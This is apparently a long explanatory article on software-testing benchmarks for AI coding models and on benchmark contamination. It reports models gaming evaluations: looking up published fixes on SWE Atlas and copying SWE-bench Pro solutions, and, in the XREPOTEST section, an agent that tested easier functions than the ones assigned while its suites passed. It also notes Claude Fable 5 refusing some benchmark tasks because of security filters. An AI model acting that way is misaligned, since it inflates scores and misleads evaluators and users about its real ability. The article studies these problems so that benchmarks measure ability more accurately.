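Models other than Claude also look up solutions. On 28 July 2026, Scale Labs announced on *SWE Atlas*, its leaderboard for a test-writing benchmark, that it had changed the dataset to stop models from looking up published fixes. It had seen leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, begin to do so. The leaderboard lists models from before and after that date together, without marking which version of the dataset each was tested on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test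 is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions.

It is sensible for a developer to use an existing fix for a bug. But newly reported bugs usually have no published fix, so a score that depends on looking up fixes overstates how well the model would do on them.

### Newer, private and newly written tasks

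SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench keep adding tasks from recent issues. If an issue is newer than the model, the model cannot have trained on its solution. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues suggested adding new tasks in this way, since their method could keep producing them with little human work. However, Chen and colleagues point out that these benchmarks are still limited in size and in the types of issue they cover. The March 2026 set from SWE-rebench has only 110 tasks, so GPT-5.4 mini's score of 17.3% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±7 points.

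New tasks also go out of date, because the next generation of models may train on them. Benchmark builders therefore have to keep replacing them, so scores from different months refer to different tasks. GPT-5.4 mini scored almost 30 points lower on SWE-rebench than on Verified, but the newer tasks may be harder, so the gap isn't a measure of contamination. A better comparison would match leaked and unleaked tasks for difficulty, an idea related to the paired test-writing sets PLT and ULT. A model may still be able to look up the fix for a recent issue, because a task can enter the benchmark only after a developer has fixed the bug.

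Private code, as in SWE-bench Pro's held-out and commercial sets, can protect against both problems for longer, but outsiders cannot examine it. Evaluators who test a model over the internet must also send it parts of the private code and trust its developer not to train on them.

The SWE-bench Pro scores that Anthropic and CAIS report, and the rapid rise that OpenAI describes, all come from the public set, so they can't show whether models improved as much on the private tasks. Anthropic does say that Claude Mythos Preview's gains were consistent across public and private coding benchmarks, and cites this as evidence against memorisation. Comparing gains is more informative than comparing one model's public and private scores, since private tasks may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

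Newly written tasks, such as DeepSWE's, have no earlier solution for a model to remember. This protection weakens once the benchmark's owner publishes the tasks and the records of successful runs, as Datacurve has done. The repositories are also public, so a model may still benefit from already being familiar with them. AI Engineer reports that a later version of DeepSWE adds safeguards against looking up solutions.

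### Licences, marker strings and closed networks

Some builders choose code with a copyleft licence, such as the GPL, hoping that AI developers will avoid training on it. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Scale Labs selected the repositories in its test-writing benchmark from SWE-bench Pro and calls them resistant to contamination for this reason. But a licence doesn't stop anyone from copying the code. When OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch. The licences may have helped, but Pro's patches are also much longer and so harder to memorise in full.

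A marker string, or canary string, is distinctive text that a benchmark's creators put in its files. AI developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends strict use of these markers, along with password protection for published datasets. Both measures protect only the benchmark's own files. Django's repository and release notes carry no SWE-bench marker, so a filter that searches for the marker would not have removed the notes that mention `edit_only`. Anthropic filters benchmark material out of its training data and still found signs of memorisation.

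The most direct way to keep a model from looking up the solution is to run it without network access. Epoch AI does this for Verified and also removes project material from after the issue's date, because the fix may already be in the test environment. DeepSWE's runs also have no internet access. This restriction makes the work less realistic, since developers normally consult documentation online, and it doesn't prevent the model from recalling a fix it learned in training.

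## Writing a test that reproduces a reported bug

A repair benchmark already has tests for the model's patch, but a developer with a new bug report usually has none that detect the bug. For each bug in SWT-Bench, Mündler and colleagues counted the project's existing tests. On average, about 117 passed both before and after the reference patch, and the suite covered 70% of the code to be patched, but almost no tests failed because of the bug and passed once it was fixed. SWT-Bench measures whether a model can write such a test.

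### Two runs and one rule

The model may submit several tests for one issue. The grader runs them before and after applying the reference patch. The submission succeeds if at least one test goes from failing to passing and no test fails on the patched code.

Take the Django bug that let usernames end in a newline, and suppose that a model writes three tests (invented here):

```python
def test_a(self):
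    with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
        validators.UnicodeUsernameValidator()("joe\n")

def test_b(self):
    with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
        validators.UnicodeUsernameValidator()("jean marc")

def test_c(self):
    with self.assertRaises(ValidationError):
        validators.UsernameValidator()("joe\n")
```

| Test | Original code | Fixed code | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
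| A | Fails | Passes | It reproduces the bug |
| B | Passes | Passes | Django has always rejected spaces, so the test is irrelevant |
| C | Fails | Fails | Django has no `UsernameValidator`, a name that appears only in the issue's title |

Submitting A alone or with B succeeds, but submitting A with C does not, because C could mislead a developer. Before anyone has written a fix, A and C both fail, and the developer may not know which failure reflects the bug. After a correct fix, C would still fail and make the fix look wrong.

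The rule also requires fixed code that behaves reliably. In 311 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, Mündler and colleagues could not run the reference patch without errors, or some of the developers' own tests failed even with it. Some Django tests were flaky because a web request occasionally returned a server error unrelated to the change. In sphinx, a documentation generator, the tool that runs the tests blocked other programs the tests needed. Slow tests in the algebra library sympy timed out. Dropping these tasks left 1,983, and the main experiments used a subset of 276 called SWT-Bench Lite.

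### Change coverage

A test that runs the faulty lines but checks the wrong value gets no credit under the success rule. Mündler and colleagues therefore also report change coverage, the share of the reference patch's changed lines that the new tests run. They check for removed lines being run in the original code and added lines in the fixed code, counting an edited line as one of each. They ignore lines that neither the existing tests nor the reference tests run, such as comments.

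Existing tests often run some of the changed lines already. A line therefore counts only if it runs more times when the new tests join the existing suite:

change coverage = (r + a) / (R + A)

Here R and A are the numbers of executable lines that the patch removes and adds, and r and a are the numbers of those lines that run more often with the new tests. Suppose a patch removes two executable lines and adds three:

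| Line | Runs with the existing tests | Runs with the new tests added | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed 1 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Removed 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Added 1 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Added 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Added 3 | 0 | 0 | No |

The change coverage is (1 + 2) / (2 + 3), or 60%. A test could reach 100% without detecting the bug, because running a line doesn't check its result. A good test can also score low. The newline patch edits two patterns that Python normally reads once, when it loads the file, no matter how many tests use them, so by the formula even a perfect new test could add no coverage. The developers' own tests average only 72% change coverage.

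### The first results

Mündler and colleagues compared several methods in 2024, all using GPT-4.

| Method | Output could be applied | Success rate | Change coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, standard patch format | 48.6% | 3.6% | 7.6% |
| One answer, simpler format | 89.5% | 9.4% | 21.5% |
| AutoCodeRover, a repair scaffold | 47.1% | 9.1% | 17.9% |
| Aider, a coding assistant | 66.7% | 12.7% | 27.8% |
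| LIBRO, a test-writing method | 92.0% | 14.1% | 23.8% |
| SWE-agent | 87.3% | 15.9% | 26.5% |
| SWE-agent, told to run its tests | 85.5% | 18.5% | 27.6% |

Much of the early difficulty came from the format in which models had to write their tests. Simply letting the model write out a whole function and name the place where it belongs, without counting line numbers, was alone enough to raise the success rate from 3.6% to 9.4%. LIBRO writes five tests, runs them and picks the one whose error best matches the issue. SWE-agent was built for repair, but with little more than new instructions it did at least as well as LIBRO.

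When told to run its tests, SWE-agent wrote a test that failed on the original code for 46.4% of the tasks. The test also passed on the fixed code for only 19.2% of all tasks, so most of the failing tests, like test C, failed on both versions.

Reproducing a bug and repairing it were also separate skills. SWE-agent reproduced 44 of the 276 bugs and repaired 50, but it did both for only 7. If the two skills were unrelated, we would expect an overlap of about 8 by chance.

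### Scores since 2024

SWT-Bench Verified is the part of the benchmark that overlaps with SWE-bench Verified. LogicStar announced a score of 84% on it in *SWT-Bench Verified* (2025). The company sells automated bug fixing, and one of Mündler's co-authors works there. Among published methods, *ReProAgent* (2026) reports 70.3% on Verified and 58.4% on Lite. The general-purpose scaffold OpenHands reached 62.4% with the small model GPT-5-mini.

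These scores cover only Python. In *Multi-SWT-Bench*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) converted the Multi-SWE-bench tasks in the same way and kept 1,963 of them, in eight languages. They tested models on a subset of 340 tasks, using the same success rule. The table shows 5 of their 12 combinations of scaffold and model.

| Scaffold and model | Some test fails on the original code | Some test goes from failing to passing | Success rate | Success rate, Python |
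|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 82.5% |
| MOpenHands, Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.3% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 67.5% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% | 67.5% |
| MOpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 64.7% | 55.3% | 62.5% |
| MSWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.6% | 13.8% | 11.8% | 20.0% |

When these models write a test that fails, it usually fails because of the bug, unlike GPT-4's tests in 2024. Claude Opus 5 now loses more tasks by submitting too many tests. On 14% of the tasks, it reproduced the bug but also submitted a test that fails on the fixed code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score depends heavily on the scaffold, rising from 11.8% in MSWE-agent to 55.3% in MOpenHands.

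All 12 combinations scored higher on Python than overall, while Claude Opus 5 scored just 52.5% on C++. But its Python score is based on 40 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±12 points. All 12 combinations attempted the same 40 tasks, so if those tasks were unusually easy, all the Python scores would be inflated. The C++ projects are the largest in the benchmark, which may explain part of the low C++ scores.

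*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 unsuccessful tests by cause. The tests came from OpenHands and AssertFlip, a tool that first writes a passing test and then reverses its assertion. Mechanical and implementation errors were more common than misunderstandings of the issue. In a task from xarray, a library for labelled data, the test had the right logic but expected two names in the wrong order. Another test, for astropy, checked only for an empty list. Adding guidance to the issue about the type of error improved 7 of 11 tests. That guidance depended on knowing how the first attempt had failed, which a developer without the fix often wouldn't know. The study used two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, so stronger models may fail differently.

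### Filtering patches with self-written tests

A model that can write a test reproducing a bug can use that test to check its own fix. Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both patches and tests, and kept a patch only if all the generated tests passed once the patch was applied. Of the patches they kept, 47.8% were correct, more than twice SWE-agent's usual precision.

The filter also discarded 80% of the correct patches. Since SWE-agent had repaired 50 of the 276 bugs, the filter would have kept about 10 correct patches and roughly as many incorrect ones. The filter could suit a team whose reviewers have little time, but not one that wants to fix as many bugs as possible.

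A filter can't double a precision that already exceeds 50%. LogicStar reported in September 2025 that its repair system resolved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, and that its precision was 80% with its test generator added. If both figures refer to the same tasks, filtering added about three points at most. A year later, the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97%, which leaves almost no incorrect patches for a filter to remove. Filtering could still help with harder tasks, where models often write incorrect patches, if the tests can distinguish good patches from bad ones.

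### Tests that know only one fix

SWT-Bench checks a test against a single correct patch, so a test can succeed on the benchmark and still give the wrong result on other patches. Test A reproduces the newline bug, but it checks only the validator for names in any alphabet, so it would pass on a patch that left the other validator broken. A test can also be too strict. One that required the validator's pattern to be exactly `^[\w.@+-]+\Z`, the text in the developer's fix, would fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code, but it would also fail on the equally good pattern that Grosse proposed in the issue.

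Developers sometimes object to generated tests that are meant to reproduce a reported bug. *Automated Generation of Issue-Reproducing Tests by Combining LLMs and Search-Based Testing* (2025) describes a bot that ran for three months in three open-source projects. It generated tests for 11 of 32 pull requests, and the developers considered only 6 of the 11 valid.

In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) grade tests against many patches for the same issue. They started with all 1,144 tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. A language model checked whether each task's official tests were strong enough and would accept other valid fixes, and people reviewed the results. This left 849 tasks. Lu and colleagues then removed 230 bugs that every system in a varied group could reproduce, leaving 619.

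For each task they collected patches from 23 models, ran the official tests on them and discarded near-duplicates. The resulting pools contain 27,749 correct patches and 54,830 incorrect ones, an average of 45 and 89 per task. Four rates summarise how well the tests do:

- **Gold Recognition Rate (GRR):** the share of tasks on which the tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch.
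- **Wrong Patch Detection Rate (WDR):** the share of incorrect patches that the tests reject, averaged over tasks.
- **Correct Patch Acceptance Rate (CAR):** the share of correct patches that the tests accept, averaged over tasks.
- **Joint Validation Rate (JVR):** the share of tasks on which the tests recognise the reference patch and judge every patch in both pools correctly.

A run that ends without a clear result earns no credit on any of the four.

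| Model | GRR | WDR | CAR | JVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.6% | 84.7% | 61.7% | 5.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest JVR, but its lead over the two Claude models could be due to chance. Its tests reject most incorrect patches, but they also reject half of the correct ones. The problem is worst on DeepSWE's long tasks, where its tests reject 97% of incorrect patches but accept only 34% of correct ones.

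A high WDR is easy to get, since a test that always fails would score 100%. Kimi K3's tests rejected every incorrect patch on 49% of the tasks but recognised the reference patch on only 33%, so on at least 16% of the tasks they rejected every incorrect patch without recognising the reference patch.

JVR, by contrast, is too strict to be a good guide to practical value. A task has 133 patches on average, and a test fails the task if it misjudges even one. If a test were right about each patch 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would judge all 133 correctly only 26% of the time. A perfect test would also fail if one patch in the pools were labeled wrongly.

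The labels are open to dispute even after the screening. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. The model's test also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. The issue doesn't specify the order or what should happen when the setting is empty. The model was clearly too strict about the empty setting, but it's less clear that it was wrong about the order.

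For filtering patches, WDR and CAR are more informative than JVR. At its average rates, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would keep about 50 of 100 correct patches and at most 11 of 100 incorrect ones, a precision of at least 81%. Claude Opus 5's tests would keep about 67 correct patches and at most 14 incorrect ones, a precision of at least 83%. Claude Opus 5 would be the better filter by this rough calculation, despite its lower JVR.

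Lu and colleagues also used these rates to choose training examples. They trained a small Qwen model on repair work, then added test-writing sessions selected either by GRR alone or by WDR, CAR and JVR together. With the same amount of added data, selecting by the three rates gave a JVR of 3.2%, compared with 2.3% for GRR alone. Both models also improved at repair, but they differed by at most one point on each of three repair benchmarks, so most of that gain came from adding test-writing sessions, however they were selected.

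### Improving the test and the fix together

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) examines whether a reproducing test helps a model repair the bug. In one example, sympy-21612, sympy left out the brackets around a denominator of the form 1/X, so a divided by 1/b was printed as "a/1/b", which equals a/b instead of ab. An incorrect fix simplifies the particular expression in the report, so the faulty code never prints it.

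The study distinguishes three kinds of test. A rigorous test reproduces the bug and rejects most plausible but incorrect fixes, for instance by checking the exact output for two expressions. A lax test also reproduces the bug but accepts many incorrect fixes. In the sympy example, the lax test checks only that the output differs from the known faulty text. A misaligned test rejects the reference patch, perhaps because the test requires the simplified expression.

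To separate rigorous from lax tests, the researchers had a language model write altered versions of each reference patch that were meant to look plausible but leave the bug in place. They then calculated the share of these versions that the generated test accepted and the developers' test rejected, and classed the half of the tests with the lower shares as rigorous. They also had OpenHands with GPT-5-mini try to repair each bug with and without the generated test.

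| Generated test | Cases | Repaired without the test | Repaired with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

SWT-Bench scores rigorous and lax tests the same, but only the rigorous ones helped the model repair bugs. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the developers' tests are used to judge both whether a generated test is rigorous and whether a repair is correct. A generated test that shares an arbitrary requirement with the developers' tests would count as rigorous and also guide the model towards a repair that passes them.

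When a model writes the test and the fix in the same session, misreading the issue can lead it to write a wrong fix and a test that the fix passes. GPT-5-mini wrote both for 433 tasks and got both wrong on 19.9% of them, nearly twice the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. In another 80 tasks, its test reproduced the bug under SWT-Bench's rule, but its fix was still wrong.

CoHarden, the method that the study proposes, tries to break this link:

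1. The model writes a test for the visible symptom before it may edit the program.
2. It writes a fix and revises the test, which must fail without the fix and pass with it.
3. A language model makes up to 12 altered versions of the fix, for example by hiding the symptom or handling only the input in the report.
4. A program runs these versions against the new test and the previous one. If more than 20% pass the new test but fail the previous one, the model has made the test too lax and must revise it, using those versions as feedback.
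5. The loop stops when the model has made a substantial change to the test without making it too lax, or after five rounds.

CoHarden doesn't need the reference patch or the developers' tests, so a developer could use it on a new bug. The table compares it with OpenHands writing a test and a fix together, on the same 433 tasks.

| Model | Repaired, OpenHands | Repaired, CoHarden | Cost per task, OpenHands | Cost per task, CoHarden |
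|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 69.4% | $0.56 | $0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 76.2% | $4.26 | $6.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.8% | 78.7% | $13.99 | $18.07 |

Extra computing time explains only part of the gain. With GPT-5-mini, five rounds of ordinary self-revision repaired 63.8% of the bugs, compared with 69.4% for CoHarden. Both parts of CoHarden seem necessary, since its result fell to 62.4% without the initial test and to 61.0% without the hardening rounds.

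Without the hardening rounds, however, the method repairs fewer bugs even though more of its tests reproduce the reported bug (82.6%, compared with 78.9% for the complete method). Reproduction rate alone would therefore favor the version that is worse for repair.

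## Writing whole test suites

A bug report identifies the behaviour to test. Developers also write tests without one, to record how the code should behave and to catch later mistakes. A benchmark for this work has no known bug to check the tests against, so its grader measures how much of the code the tests run, or how many deliberately added faults they catch.

### Line coverage and mutation score

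Suppose that a shop ships orders of 50 dollars or more for free and charges 5 dollars for smaller ones. A programmer might write the rule and two tests like this:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5

def test_large_order():
    assert shipping_fee(100) == 0

def test_small_order():
    assert shipping_fee(10) == 5
```

Line coverage is the share of the program's executable lines that run during the tests. Both tests run the condition. The first also runs the line that returns 0 and the second runs the line that returns 5, so together they reach 100% line coverage.

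Mutation score measures whether the tests would detect a fault. A tool makes copies of the code, called mutants, usually with one small change each, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests catch a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants they catch. The table shows the fees that the original and three mutants return, with wrong fees in bold.

| Condition for free shipping | Order of 100 | Order of 10 | Order of 50 | Order of 49 |
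|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: `total >= 50` | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Result negated: `not total >= 50` | **5** | **0** | **5** | **0** |
| ">" for "≥": `total > 50` | 0 | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| 49 for 50: `total >= 49` | 0 | 5 | 0 | **0** |

The two tests catch only the first mutant, so their mutation score is 33% despite full coverage. A test at 50 would catch the second mutant, and a test at 49 would catch the third.

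*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 178 publications, divides a test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and calls the code, and an oracle, which checks the result. Line coverage depends only on the prefix. If the programmer kept the two calls to `shipping_fee` but deleted the comparisons with the expected fee, coverage would stay at 100% but the mutation score would fall to zero.

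Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave the same as the original program. If every order comes to a whole number of dollars, `total > 49` gives the same fee as `total >= 50`, so no test can catch that change, but if an order can cost $49.50, the change is a real fault. No method can identify every equivalent mutant automatically, and even perfect tests score below 100% if any remain in the count.

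The tests must also pass on the correct code. A test that expects a fee of 7 dollars for an order of 100 fails on the original and on all three mutants, so it would get a perfect mutation score if the grader counted it. Graders therefore run the tests on the original first. Some then drop only the tests that fail there, while others give the whole suite a zero. This choice can change a score greatly.

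### Testing one function

The simplest design gives the model a single function. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, built a benchmark called ULT from 3,909 Python functions in a large public collection of code. They kept only functions that have a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 and can run without other parts of their project. Cyclomatic complexity rises with the number of branches in the code, and `shipping_fee` has a complexity of 2. The model writes up to five tests, one at a time. Before each new test, it sees its earlier ones and has to write a different one.

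To reduce contamination, Huang and colleagues included a function in ULT only if they found no tests for it in the collection. They searched by name, for instance for `test_shipping_fee`, so they could have missed tests with other names. A model may also have seen the function itself during training, even if it never saw a test for it.

PLT, the deliberately leaked counterpart to ULT, is meant to show how much public tests help. According to the paper's methods section, PLT has 18,169 functions, including all of ULT, so about 14,300 of them have public tests. According to the introduction, however, PLT contains only functions with public tests.

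The results leave the effect of the leak unclear. Huang and colleagues tested 12 small and medium-sized models with downloadable weights. Their abstract reports that 41% of the tests were correct on ULT and 47% on PLT, but their detailed results show a much wider gap, with averages of 13% and 48% for the first test. Mutation scores were 40.2% on ULT and 50.8% on PLT, but even that difference may not come from memorized tests. Developers may be more likely to write tests for functions that are easy to test, which would make PLT easier even for a model that had seen none of those tests.

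Huang and colleagues also compared how well each model writes tests with how well it writes code. The correlation was 0.79 on ULT and 0.52 on PLT. They take the higher correlation on ULT as evidence that its scores depend less on memorised tests, but the comparison covered only 12 models, so the difference could be due to chance.

The coverage figures for ULT appear to include lines run by incorrect tests. Gemma 3 27B's first test was correct for 17.8% of the ULT functions, yet its first tests covered 41.1% of the lines on average. If only correct tests had counted, average coverage could not have exceeded 17.8%. A test can run many lines before it fails on a wrong expected value, so this kind of coverage is a poor measure of whether the tests are usable.

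### Testing a file

In *TESTGENEVAL*, Jain, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) gave models a whole source file and asked for a complete test suite. They used 1,210 pairs of code and test files from 11 of the Python projects in SWE-bench. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they counted coverage only from tests that passed. The table shows five of the ten models they tested.

| Model | Line coverage | Mutation score | Suites in which at least one test passes | Suites in which every test passes |
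|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.2% | 18.8% | 64.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.0% | 16.4% | 73.1% | 17.7% |
| Codestral 22B | 33.0% | 14.2% | 72.7% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.6% | 15.4% | 60.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeekCoder 16B | 28.2% | 12.1% | 63.7% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o had the best coverage and mutation score, although it rarely wrote a suite in which every test passed. Longer suites have more chances to contain a mistake, and suite length varied between models. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an average of 36 tests per suite and DeepSeekCoder 16B wrote 16. Rejecting any suite with a failing test would therefore favour models that write fewer tests.

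Models added very little to test suites that developers had finished. When Jain and colleagues removed the last test from a file and asked models for a replacement, no model's new test raised coverage by more than half a percentage point. The new tests mostly ran code that the remaining tests already covered.

Mutation testing takes a lot of computing time because the suite has to run again for every mutant. Jain and colleagues allowed an hour per file, and 20% of the files still ran out of time. They let users skip mutation testing because coverage and mutation score were highly correlated across their results. But skipping it removes the check on whether the tests detect faults, and they describe mutation score as much harder to game than coverage.

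They also warn that a generated test can treat a bug as correct behaviour. Suppose the shop's programmer had typed `>` instead of the correct `>=`. A model that reads the code might write a test that expects a 5-dollar fee for an order of exactly 50. The test would pass, and it would even catch a mutant that changed `>` to `>=`. Any benchmark that takes the existing code as correct rewards such a test. The test would still be useful for detecting later changes, but it would fail if someone fixed the bug. Jain and colleagues recommend that developers check all generated tests.

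### Beyond Python

*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) had models write tests for 3,642 functions from projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. In the main experiment, the model saw only the function and the outline of its class. It had one attempt and could not run any code. The grader then placed the model's tests in the real project.

Most of the suites failed. GPT-5.2 did best in Go, where every test passed for 25.8% of the functions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best in PHP, with 26.9%. Many suites called functions that did not exist or misused real ones. Showing the model the rest of the file often helped, raising GPT-5.2's pass rate in Go to 37.7%.

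The average mutation score across all 14 models was 3.2% in Go, Rust and Ruby. Le Quang and colleagues could not find suitable mutation tools for the other two languages. They gave a score of zero to every suite that did not compile or contained a failing test, and these zeros explain most of the low average. In Go, 25.8% of GPT-5.2's suites passed, and those suites caught 77.0% of the mutants. Multiplying the two percentages gives 19.8%, close to the model's reported score of 19.6%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's passing suites caught 82.2%. These high figures probably come from the easier functions, since a model is more likely to write a passing suite for simple code.

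Le Quang and colleagues also ran Claude Code on a smaller set of functions, this time letting it access the repository and run and revise its tests. The table compares its results with single answers from the same model.

| Language | Passing suites: single answer | Passing suites: agent | Coverage: single answer | Coverage: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 42.6% | 98.4% | 54.0% | 69.9% |
| Rust | 38.5% | 72.3% | 21.2% | 38.9% |
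| Ruby | 30.0% | 78.6% | 28.8% | 41.2% |
| PHP | 48.3% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 17.1% |
| Julia | 45.5% | 72.7% | 46.3% | 38.8% |

The agent wrote more passing suites in every language, but in PHP and Julia those suites covered less of the code. In PHP, it often tested an easier function instead of the one it was assigned. Only 27.6% of its PHP suites called the assigned function directly, compared with 98.9% of the single answers. In Julia, several versions of a function can share a name, and the tests sometimes ran the wrong version.

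Le Quang and colleagues call this share of direct calls the invocation rate and propose it as a separate measure. It can be too strict, because developers often test an internal function through the public function that calls it. In PHP, though, the fall in coverage shows that the tests missed much of the assigned code. Chu and colleagues found a similar problem in the wider literature. Running and repairing tests helps make them executable, but its effect on correct assertions and fault detection varies.

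### Testing a described behaviour

The test-writing tasks in *SWE Atlas* are closer to a request from a colleague. Each of the 90 tasks gives an agent a repository in Go, Python, C or TypeScript and describes a behaviour that needs tests. The agent has to find the relevant code and decide what to check.

One task concerns paperless-ng, an application for storing scanned documents. The user asks for five integration tests of its export feature. Integration tests check that several parts of a program work together. One test should export all documents, empty the database, import the documents again and confirm that nothing was lost. Another should check that a second export skips unchanged files but copies a file again if its timestamp has changed. The other three cover altered file contents, deleted documents and changed file names.

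An answer has to pass three checks:

1. **List of tests.** The agent submits a list of the tests it has added. Claude Opus 4.5 compares the list with the agent's patch.
2. **Removal of the relevant code.** The grader runs the listed tests on the working program, where they must all pass. It then replaces the code under test with a stub, a placeholder that raises an error or returns a fixed value. Every listed test must now fail.
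3. **Expert checklist.** Claude Opus 4.5 grades the tests against a list of requirements written by software engineers, with 17.1 items per task on average. The answer must meet every mandatory item.

For the export task, the mandatory items include testing whether importing into an empty database restores all the documents and whether old directories disappear after files move. Optional items include putting the tests in the existing test file and reusing its helper functions, but these don't affect the score.

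The second check is much coarser than ordinary mutation testing. A stub removes the whole behaviour, so a test can pass this check without detecting a subtle fault such as `>` in place of `>=`. The check can also reject a good test. If the stub made `shipping_fee` always return 5, the test for a small order would still pass, and the agent would fail the task because every test has to fail on the stub.

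The *SWE Atlas* paper describes a case from paperless-ngx in which the stub for an email-processing function always returned 0. GPT-5.4 tested the function on messages the program had already seen, checking that it returned 0 and left them alone. The test passed on the stub because the stub did nothing. The paper calls this test weak, and by itself it could not distinguish working code from missing code. But the paper also criticises agents for rarely testing what a function should not do, and such tests often pass when the function does nothing. To satisfy both demands, the agent would have to add to the same test a message that the function should process.

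The same rule discourages long suites, because each extra test is another chance to fail the task. Models that wrote more tests failed the second check more often, and in the first published results GPT-5.4, the leading model in the shared scaffold, wrote the fewest. This pattern is partly a consequence of the grading, though SWE Atlas presents it as a reward for precise tests.

Checklist failures were the most common kind, so the results depend heavily on the model that grades the checklist. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed closely with human graders on 200 items from across SWE Atlas (Cohen's kappa was 0.88). Three experts also reviewed each task, and the builders removed any checklist item that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Still, one wrong judgment on a mandatory item can change a task's result.

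When the benchmark appeared, the best models scored below 45%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67%.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 55.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 53.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 44.4% |

The rise since GPT-5.4 is probably real, especially since Scale's July change to the dataset made it harder to look up solutions. The ranking of the top models is less certain. The leaderboard gives Fable 5.1 a margin of error of ±5.3 points, but that figure seems to treat its three runs of each task as independent. If each task counts as one result, the margin is almost ±10 points, so its five-point lead over Claude Opus 5 could be chance. Claude Fable 5 refused some tasks because they triggered its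 security filters. Scale counted these refusals as failures, since a user would run into them too.

### Testing from a specification

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to write a full test suite for a command-line application from a written specification, without any of its code. The 165 applications come from ProgramBench, in which models rebuild a program. The median specification has about 5,600 words, and the median reference suite has 679 tests. A coding agent wrote those reference tests for ProgramBench, using the working program and the project's own tests.

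Egashira and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the specifications from the reference tests. They then had agents build programs and write tests from each draft. When a failure seemed to come from an unclear or contradictory passage, they revised the passage. They continued until they could attribute fewer than 5% of the failing generated tests to the specification.

The builders made the mutants with an agent rather than a tool that swaps operators. For each mutant, they paired a section of the specification with a reference test for it, and the agent changed the program to break the requirement that the test checks while disturbing as little else as possible. Of the resulting mutants, 73% fail exactly one reference test. The builders dropped any mutant that its intended reference test did not catch, so no remaining mutant is equivalent to the original program and a score of 100% is possible.

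The grader ignores any test that fails on the original program and counts the mutants that the rest catch. The table also shows how well each agent did at building the application from the same specification.

| Agent's model | Tests that pass on the original | Mutation score | Cost of the test suite | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 | 91.8% |
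| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | $0.14 | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | $0.03 | 65.4% |

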